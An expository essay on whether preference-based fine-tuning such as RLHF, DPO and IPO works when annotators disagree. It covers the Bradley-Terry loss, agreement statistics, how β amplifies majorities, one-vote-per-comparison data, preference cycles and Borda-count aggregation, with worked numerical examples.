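# Whether preference-based fine-tuning can succeed when annotators disagree, and why group-level consistency matters

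## How human choices train a model, and what agreement measures

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language or image model, after its main training, using people's choices between pairs of its outputs. Researchers call these people annotators, and call each choice between two outputs for the same prompt a comparison. Developers use the method when nobody can write down a rule for a good output. Few people could specify in advance what makes a reply tactful, but most can pick the better of two replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this difference as a core reason the method works. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In current language models, developers combine it with imitation of example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

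Suppose ten annotators read the same two answers to a question. Six choose answer A, four choose answer B, and a developer trains a model on the result. Whether this training can move the model toward what the ten people want depends on why four of them chose B. If they read carelessly and would choose A on a second look, the majority has found what everyone wants. If they wanted a different sort of answer, the ten have no shared preference, and a model that always gives A fails four of them. The vote count is the same in both cases. The vote share, p, is the fraction of the group that would choose A (here 0.6, if the ten are the whole group), and the majority margin is the distance of p from one half (here 0.1).

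### From a choice to a training signal

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, before any preference training, is the reference model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so nine outputs gave 36 comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward outputs with high scores. The whole procedure is called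 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. In the ten-person example, a developer who works this way never sees the six-to-four split. The developer gets one vote, for A or for B, and adds it to pooled data, which combines comparisons from many annotators without recording who made each one.

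To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two outputs, and r(x,A) is the score of A as an answer to x. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator chooses A over B. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

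Training then consists of adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where D is the set of comparisons, y_w is the output that the annotator chose, y_l is the one that the annotator rejected, and 𝔼 stands for the average over D. The loss is small when chosen outputs score well above rejected ones. Image generators can go through the same procedure, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the effect of the loss in terms of win rates: the reward model's predicted probabilities move toward the frequencies in the data, which for a six-to-four vote means toward 60%.

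The reinforcement learning step looks for a model that earns high scores without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this expression, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training produces output y for prompt x, θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty stops the model from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer and keeps it among outputs that the reward model can score accurately.

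Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their argument starts from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward r, the best model has a closed form, in which each output's reference probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives

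$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

with π* for the best model and Z(x) for the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and for B, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between them. Z(x) cancels. What remains, with the model in training in place of π*, is a score that needs no separate network:

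$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The difference in square brackets in the first formula measures how much more or less likely the model has made an output since training began, and β times that difference is the output's score. If β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, A's score is about 0.14 higher than B's, which implies a prediction that annotators choose A about 53% of the time. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the rejected output has the higher score.

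Both routes discard the strength of a preference before training starts. Some early projects let annotators rate it on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert notes, reduced the rating to a plain choice. An annotator who prefers A because B is offensive and one who prefers A because B is slightly wordy contribute the same data point.

### Why choices differ

Sometimes one person's judgments conflict with each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an extreme case in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are ratings, so the case does not carry over directly to choices between two outputs, but it is hard to imagine a stable preference behind the scores. Other inconsistencies look less like carelessness. An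 annotator rated a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader is thinking about at the time.

Between-person disagreement occurs when annotators choose different replies in the same comparison. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other begins with sympathy and proposes a single practice run. Two annotators could make opposite choices and repeat them every time they were asked.

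Such disagreement may also occur between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The ten annotators in the opening example could be five counsellors, who read it as "supportive", and five engineers, who read it as "actionable". If all five counsellors and one engineer choose A, and the other four engineers choose B, the total is still six to four, but "60% prefer A" describes neither group. Asking everyone twice would not reveal the problem, because each person interprets the word fairly consistently. It is also unclear whether the two groups want different things or only answered different questions. A better question would resolve the disagreement only in the second case.

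Pooling annotators' choices works well when their errors are random. If eleven annotators each have an independent 0.7 probability of picking the answer the group really wants, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for tasks where annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and face a question that captures those views. They doubt that it holds for judgments about values, partly because the errors may not be symmetric. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the more inconsistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Asymmetric errors would be a serious problem for pooling, but the finding could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

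Pooling does nothing of the kind for differing wishes. More votes give a more exact estimate of p, and the minority is still there.

### Agreement statistics

Studies of annotation usually report one of three numbers. One is percent agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators make the same choice, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two annotators. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the contractors who produced their training data, and described agreement as quite high. But two annotators who chose by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

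Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement two annotators would reach by chance if each chose at random but kept their own overall rate of choosing "A". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. If two annotators agree 73% of the time and each choose A, the first-listed output, in half of all cases, then by chance they would both choose A a quarter of the time and both choose B another quarter. P_e is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46, a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The even split is a reasonable assumption when software shuffles the display order. If A always came from the newer of two models and both annotators chose it 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same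 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, missing judgments, and graded ratings. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between two judgments of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset. For plain choices, disagreement is 0 or 1. For ratings, it can grow with the distance between them, so that 10 and 100 disagree more than 10 and 20. In the 73% case, with plenty of data, alpha is also about 0.46.

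None of these numbers separates error from differing preferences. Two careless annotators can produce the same kappa as two careful ones with opposed tastes, and only asking the same person the same questions repeatedly would begin to distinguish the two cases. The numbers also don't show how a group divides. Two randomly chosen members agree 73% of the time if the group splits 84 to 16 on every comparison, but also if it is unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. The first group has a clear majority on every comparison, while the second has none on more than half of them. Among the ten people who voted six to four for A, 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 47%, which is slightly below the 50% expected from coin-tossing even though A has a majority.

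### Group-level consistency

Group-level consistency is the degree to which a group's pooled choices form a single, coherent preference. It has three measurable parts. The first is the majority's margin. The second is stability, meaning that the same majority appears when a researcher samples other members of the group. The third is the absence of cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

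The word "margin" can be misleading in the DPO literature. For instance, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the gap between the ratings that language models gave to two answers, which does not measure how many people would choose each.

The invented votes below show how the parts come apart. Each row gives the votes of one sample from a much larger group.

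| Sample | A against B | B against C | A against C | Majority margin | Same majority in a new sample of this size? | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 4–1 | 4–1 | 4–1 | 0.30 | Doubtful | No |
| 10,000 people | 5,200–4,800 | 5,200–4,800 | 5,200–4,800 | 0.02 | Almost certain | No |
| 900 people | 600–300 | 600–300 | 300–600 | 0.17 | Almost certain | Yes |

The five people have the widest margin but provide the weakest evidence. If the population were evenly divided, three in eight samples of five would still split at least four to one in either direction. The opening example is even weaker evidence, because an evenly divided population would produce a split of six to four or wider in about 75% of samples of ten. Even if A's true vote share is 0.6, a new panel of ten would favor A only 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time, and favor B 17% of the time.

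The 900 people fall into three blocs of 300. One bloc ranks the outputs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The cycle is a problem for the training methods above because they would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C), and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers can satisfy. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, reliance on the Bradley-Terry formula restricts RLHF to preferences that one score can express and that contain no cycles. The best fit to these 900 votes gives all three outputs the same score, as it would if the group had no preference among them.

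### Four meanings of success

In the earlier example of six votes for A and four for B, the tuned model might always give answer A. Whether the training succeeded would then depend on what it was for.

One possible aim is to predict individual votes. If 60% of annotators prefer A, a predictor that does not know who is voting can do no better than to choose A every time, and it will be right in 60% of cases. Ouyang and colleagues report this kind of accuracy for their reward models, which predicted the choices of contractors in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out contractors with 69.6%. The highest accuracy the models could have reached depends on how the contractors split, and their 73% agreement with each other is consistent with different splits. If they split 84 to 16 on every comparison, the maximum is 84%, and the models had room to improve. If they were unanimous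 on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the maximum is 73%, and the models nearly reached it.

If the aim is instead to follow the majority, a model that always gives A succeeds completely. Researchers often test for something close to this with a win rate, which is how often people choose one model's output over another's. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but that result includes the effect of the earlier imitation stage. Comparing the trained model with the reference model isolates movement toward the group, meaning how much preference training itself improves the match between outputs and what members choose.

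A third candidate is average satisfaction, which can favor the option the majority rejected. Suppose the six who chose A rate it 7 out of 10 and B 6, while the four who chose B rate it 8 and A 2. The average rating is 5.0 for A and 6.8 for B. A model that moves from B to A follows the majority but lowers the group's average satisfaction. Nobody could tell this from the votes, because they don't record how strongly people felt.

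The last option is to reproduce the spread of views, with A in about 60% of replies and B in about 40%. This has some appeal for matters of taste or opinion, but it can be plainly wrong for matters of fact. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should perhaps learn that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it half the time.

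A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so two experiments can report opposite results without contradicting each other. Training methods also differ in what they optimise. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that standard DPO often skews a model toward majority preferences, and that some variants instead minimise the loss for the worst-off group or model the distribution of beliefs across groups. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority when the text disproportionately affects that minority, which on some comparisons would mean training the model against the majority vote.

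## What training learns from a split vote, in theory

In the ten-person example, a developer who collected every vote would know that 60% of the group chose A. With enough votes on a comparison, the developer could use simple calculus to predict how that split affects reward modelling and DPO. Both methods favor A, often by much more than six to four. Problems arise when the developer has only one vote per comparison.

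### The score gap that fits a split vote

Take one prompt and two outputs, and suppose that a share p of the group prefers A. Let d be the score gap, r(x,A) − r(x,B). Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a vote for A costs −log σ(d) and a vote for B costs −log σ(−d), so the average cost per vote is

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is

$$L'(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

The slope is zero where σ(d) = p, which is where the predicted share equals the actual one. Because σ(d) rises steadily with d, there is only one such point, and it is the minimum. Solving for d gives

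$$d^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the log-odds of the vote, which is 0 for an even split, 0.41 for six to four and 1.39 for eight to two. A split vote is therefore still useful to a reward model, because it produces a small gap in the majority's favor that grows with the majority's margin.

The slope also gives the direction of each training step. The gap widens while the prediction is below p and narrows while it is above p. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a version of this for DPO, in which an output's probability rises only if the data favor it more than the current model predicts. A majority for A can therefore push a model away from A. If votes on similar prompts have already led the model to predict 75% for A, a 60% vote for A lowers the prediction.

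### How β amplifies a majority

In DPO, the score gap is β times the log of the change in the odds of A over B since training began. Setting this equal to the log-odds of the vote gives

$$\beta \ln\left(\frac{\pi^*(A)/\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

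*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) derives this formula for perfectly optimised DPO and RLHF, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that the two methods have the same optimum even when preferences don't follow that model, provided that some finite set of scores fits the votes best. A unanimous vote doesn't meet this condition, because the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is infinite.

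The last three columns below give the factor by which training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B at the optimum.

| Vote share p | Log-odds | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 | 16 | 1,050,000 |

An even split leaves the odds unchanged at every β. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and a majority of 55% multiplies the odds by about 7. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give A or B. At p = 0.6 and β = 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time when it gives either, which reproduces the spread of views in the group. At β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, so it almost always follows the majority. Reproducing the spread of views and following the majority are two of the competing aims of preference training,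 and the choice between them depends on β, which is usually used to limit drift from the reference model.

The outcome also depends on the reference model's odds. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write B as A, multiplying the odds of A over B by 58 still leaves B more likely.

### Why real training stops short

In practice, models are far from these optima. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the majority's choice a higher probability than the rejected output. Four openly available preference-trained models scored between 40% and 42% on one dataset. Perfect optimisation would have given 93% to 99% at the median of the β values they tried. Adjusting for output length raised the scores only to 53% or 54%. Some of this gap may arise because the models' developers trained them on other comparisons. But Chen and colleagues also ran DPO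 themselves and checked the comparisons they had trained on. When a model with 2.8 billion parameters reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

Part of the explanation is that the reference odds can be very lopsided. Suppose A and B are both 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reference model gives B's tokens a probability 22% higher on average. Over 100 tokens, that mild preference compounds to odds of more than 400 million to one for B. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO reverses such a ranking only when the loss on the pair falls below −log σ(βc), where c is the log of the reference odds against the majority's choice, here A. In this example c is about 20, so with β at 0.1 the model must predict at least an 88% chance that an annotator prefers A before A becomes the more likely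 output. Training on a 60% vote would leave the model short of that threshold even at the optimum, while a 90% vote would get it there after a great deal of training.

Narrow majorities also push the model only weakly at the start of training. DPO begins with the tuned model equal to the reference model, so every score gap is 0 and every prediction is 50%. The slope of the loss is then 0.5 − p, whose size is the majority's distance from 50%. A comparison that splits 55 to 45 therefore pushes the model one-sixth as hard as one that splits 80 to 20. Developers usually make few passes over the data and stop when the loss on held-out comparisons begins to rise.

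Stopping training early does not necessarily leave the group worse off. A model rarely writes A or B word for word, so its style can move toward what members choose without reversing the ranking of any recorded pair. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (judged by GPT-4) both rose early in training, but win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They speculate that widening the score gaps too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired before preference training. If they are right, a developer can rely on the formula for the direction of training but not for deciding when to stop.

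### Errors that shrink a majority and errors that reverse it

So far p has been the share of recorded votes for A, and some of those votes may be mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model mistakes as random flips: each vote has the same chance e of landing on the wrong side. If p is the share who really prefer A, the recorded share is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

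Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Randomly flipping each vote with probability e multiplies the majority's margin over one half by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below one half, so pooling cancels the errors in the sense that the majority stays on the same side. For example, if the true majority share p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.68, and the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

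The strength of the signal does change. In the same example, at β = 0.1, the optimal factor falls from about a million to about 1,900. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this with a modified loss:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{vote as recorded}) - e\,L(\text{vote reversed})}{1-2e}$$

On average over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss that error-free votes would have given. The bound on the trained model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the bound for error-free votes therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data when e is 0.2, and 25 times as much when e is 0.4. The proof assumes a simplified model class, good coverage of possible outputs and a known flip rate.

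That last assumption is a problem because a recorded share of 68% for A can come from either an 80% majority with a fifth of votes flipped or a 68% majority with no mistakes. In the second case, the correction treats sincere minority votes as mistakes and trains the model as though 80% preferred A.

Systematic error is worse than random error. Suppose 60% of a group would prefer A on a careful reading, but B is longer, and 30% of A's supporters skim both answers and pick the longer one. B's supporters make no mistakes. The recorded share for A is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so B wins the vote even though only 18% of all votes are wrong. Keeping the error rate below one half doesn't prevent this, because the errors all favor B. Collecting more votes the same way would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

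### How many votes it takes to find the majority

Even error-free votes can mislead when there are few of them. If n members, drawn independently from the group, vote on one comparison, and A has the true majority, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that A fails to win the sample:

$$P(\text{A does not win}) \le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the flip rate.) Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of votes that guarantees a 95% chance of finding the majority:

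$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2\,(p-1/2)^2} \approx \frac{1.5}{(p-1/2)^2}$$

That comes to about 38 votes at p = 0.7, 150 at p = 0.6 and 600 at p = 0.55. Halving the margin quadruples the number. These figures are sufficient but not necessary, since an exact binomial calculation gives a little under half as many in each case. Random flips raise the requirement by shrinking the margin. With e at 0.2, a 60% majority looks like a 56% majority, and the same guarantee takes about 420 votes instead of 150.

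This requires the votes to be independent. If 150 annotators come from one agency and follow the same written guideline, their votes may contain much less information about the wider group than 150 independent votes would.

An agreement statistic gives a rough idea of the margin before anyone collects hundreds of votes. Two randomly chosen members agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has probability

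$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

At p = 0.8, agreement is 68%. Because the formula squares the margin, a modest majority raises agreement only slightly above chance. At p = 0.6, agreement is 52%, and with evenly balanced choices Cohen's kappa is 0.04. Even then, 150 votes would very probably show which output most annotators prefer, though a researcher who saw only the kappa might conclude that the annotators had nothing in common.

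### The ceiling on predicting individual votes

Low agreement does limit how well any model can predict single votes. As in the ten-person example, a predictor that doesn't know who is voting does best to side with the majority every time, so its accuracy on a comparison is at most the larger of p and 1 − p. Over a whole dataset,

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{average of } \max(p,\, 1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{average majority margin}$$

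Pairwise agreement bounds this ceiling. Agreement exceeds one half by twice the average squared margin, and no margin is larger than one half, so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when every comparison has the same margin. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, so their ceiling could be anywhere from 73% to 84%.

A low ceiling on accuracy in predicting individual votes doesn't stop a model from learning which way the majority leans. If every comparison in a dataset splits 55 to 45, a reward model that always sides with the majority predicts 55% of individual votes, which looks like failure. One that sides with the majority on only four-fifths of comparisons predicts 53%. A test on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error could easily hide the difference. To find out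 whether a model has learned the majority's direction, a researcher has to collect several votes on each test comparison and score the model against the majority.

### One vote per comparison

Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use one annotator per comparison or publish only the winner. The recorded share of votes for A is then always 0 or 1, however the group is split. If 60% of the group prefers A, a single annotator has a 40% chance of choosing B, in which case the data will show B as the unanimous choice.

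Azar and colleagues first described what unanimous votes do to DPO in 2023. When every vote favors the same output, p/(1 − p) is infinite and stays infinite when raised to the power 1/β. The optimal model therefore never produces the rejected output, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for straying from the reference model no longer works. In their example, 80% of the group prefers one output, but a small sample records the share as 100%. With three votes, this would happen 51% of the time. The model then learns to exclude an output that a fifth of the group prefers.

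They argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its score gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Cho, Park and Lee (2024) point out in *VPO* that the DPO loss on a single pair keeps pushing the score gap up without limit, and give this as one reason why DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data.

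Azar and colleagues' remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error. Let h be the log of the change in the odds of A over B since training began. A vote for A sets a target of 1/(2β) for h, and a vote for B sets a target of −1/(2β). Squared error is smallest at the average of its targets, so for two outputs that annotators compare only with each other, the optimum is

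$$h^* = \frac{p - 1/2}{\beta}$$

The formula thus uses the majority margin directly, and h stays finite even for a unanimous vote. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by 2.7 under IPO and by 58 under DPO. A unanimous vote multiplies them by 148 under IPO and without limit under DPO. Azar and colleagues didn't test a language model, but they ran a toy experiment with three outputs and one vote on each pair, in which A beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

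IPO limits the damage from a misleading single vote but can't detect that the vote is misleading. If the one recorded vote goes to B, IPO aims to multiply B's odds by 148, against the wishes of the 60% who prefer A. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that IPO sets the same target for every recorded pair. A uniform target amplifies the signal from pairs with a small true score gap and dampens it from pairs with a large one.

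When a developer has vote counts, the obvious fix is to use them to set the training target. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used an early version of this idea, giving each option a target of one half when an annotator judged them equally good. Cho and colleagues generalise this by estimating p as (v_A + c)/(v_A + v_B + 2c), where v_A and v_B are the votes for each output and c sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward one half. With c = 1, a count of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and a count of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. A lone vote gives 0.67, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by about 1,000 instead of making them infinite. On forum comments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its reference model in 52% of comparisons under an automatic judge, against 42% for plain DPO. With a smaller model, the difference was within the margin of error. People also voted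 on each comment separately, so the counts are only a proxy for choices between two outputs.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead train several models on separate portions of the data and combine them in a way that favors what the models agree on. This resembles checking whether the majority preference is stable across the data, because a preference that appears in only one portion has little influence on the result. Their guarantee covers an idealized setting that treats each output separately.

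Single votes are less of a problem when a model generalises across prompts. Suppose 150 users ask for help with nerves before a presentation, and for each prompt one annotator chooses between a brisk reply and a sympathetic one. If the network represents all 150 comparisons as the same contrast, it has to fit one score gap to all 150 votes. With 60% favouring sympathy, the best fit is ln(1.5), just as if 150 people had voted on one pair. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) gives a formula for this sharing in DPO. The score gap on one pair changes by a weighted sum over all training pairs, and each weight depends partly on how similar the difference between outputs is in the two pairs.

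The votes pool in this way only if the data contain many similar comparisons and training stops before the model memorises each one. Once it has memorised them, it treats each single label as if the vote had been unanimous. The same p must also apply to all the comparisons that share a contrast. If the contrast combines prompts on which the group wants different things, or subgroups with opposite wishes, the fitted share is an average that may describe none of them.

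*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that pooling across prompts works, but unevenly. The paper compared the predictions of a reward model trained on plain choices with vote shares for 150 pairs of outputs. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Some of that difference came from unfamiliar data, since the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69 on the kinds of data the model had trained on. The vote shares were themselves guesses by three annotators of how many people out of ten would prefer each output. Still, the model tracked the group's split less well on open-ended prompts, where people have more room to want different things.

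## What pooled comparisons cannot show about groups

When two subgroups want opposite things, a score that fits their pooled votes may describe neither subgroup. Even with unlimited votes on every pair of outputs, the developer in both examples below can't tell what the group wants.

### A cycle and a difference in intensity

The first example is the earlier cycle among 900 people. Three equal blocs rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so every pair has a two-thirds majority, yet the best-fitting scores are equal. The reason is that each score has to serve two comparisons at once. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is zero when

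$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = p_{AB} + p_{AC}$$

where p_AB is the share that chooses A over B. Only the totals have to match. In the cycle, the right-hand side is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for A, and it is also 1 for B and C. Equal scores give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so they satisfy all three conditions.

The second example has two outputs and no possibility of a cycle. Suppose that each person has their own rewards for A and B and chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. Sixty percent prefer A with a reward gap of 2, so each of them picks A 88% of the time. The other 40% prefer B with a gap of 4 and pick B 98% of the time. A's share of the pooled comparisons is

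$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.528 + 0.007 \approx 0.536$$

But the average reward gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favors B. At β = 0.1, pooled training multiplies the odds of A by about 4, whereas a method that maximized average reward under the same penalty would multiply the odds of B by about 55.

The logistic curve causes the discrepancy because it flattens as the gap between outputs grows. Doubling a gap from 2 to 4 doubles its weight in the average but raises the chance of choosing the preferred output only from 88% to 98%. Even if the 40% who prefer B did so infinitely strongly, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

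In this model, someone prefers an output "strongly" if they reliably choose it over the other, and the reward gap measures only that reliability. A person who cares a great deal but reads carelessly therefore has a smaller gap than a person with a trivial but very steady taste. Average reward is a reasonable measure of average satisfaction only if everyone's choices are equally noisy, or at least if differences in noise are unrelated to which output people prefer.

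### Pooled training ranks outputs by total wins

The condition on totals holds well beyond the cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They assume a finite set of outputs, unlimited comparisons with every pair equally likely, and a model free to give each output any score, with an optional penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, one output gets a higher score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda count:

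$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of outputs, and p(a,b) is the share of pooled choices that favor a over b, with p(a,a) set to one half. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average success against all others. The proof uses the condition on totals. An output's predicted wins rise with its score, so if a had more actual wins than b but did not have a higher score, the condition could not hold for both outputs.

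Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which this goes badly wrong. In their example, 60% of people value output A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The 10% who value B at 1 all value A at 0. Everyone chooses the output they value more. The best-fitting reward model gives scores of about 1.03 to A, 1.17 to B and 0 to C, and the last column below shows its predictions.

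| Comparison | Actual share for the first output | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

A is the first choice of 60% of the group, beats both B and C, and has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C). The reward model still ranks B first, because B's very large win over C counts for more than its loss to A. The group's preferences contain no cycle, and every majority is at least 60%.

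Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards insincere voting. If A's supporters in this example all claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall sharply and A would come first. A developer who trained on those votes would get the right winner, but the data would misstate what A's supporters prefer.

Pooled training ranks outputs by their average value to the group if each person's deviations from that average are independent across outputs and all follow the same distribution (with a mild condition to rule out odd cases). Ordinary random error can meet these conditions, which is why pooling cancels it. The deviations in the intensity example don't meet them, because a majority with a moderate preference for one output faces a minority with a strong preference for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income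 users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Leaving out the grant spares most users a small inconvenience but does serious harm to a few.

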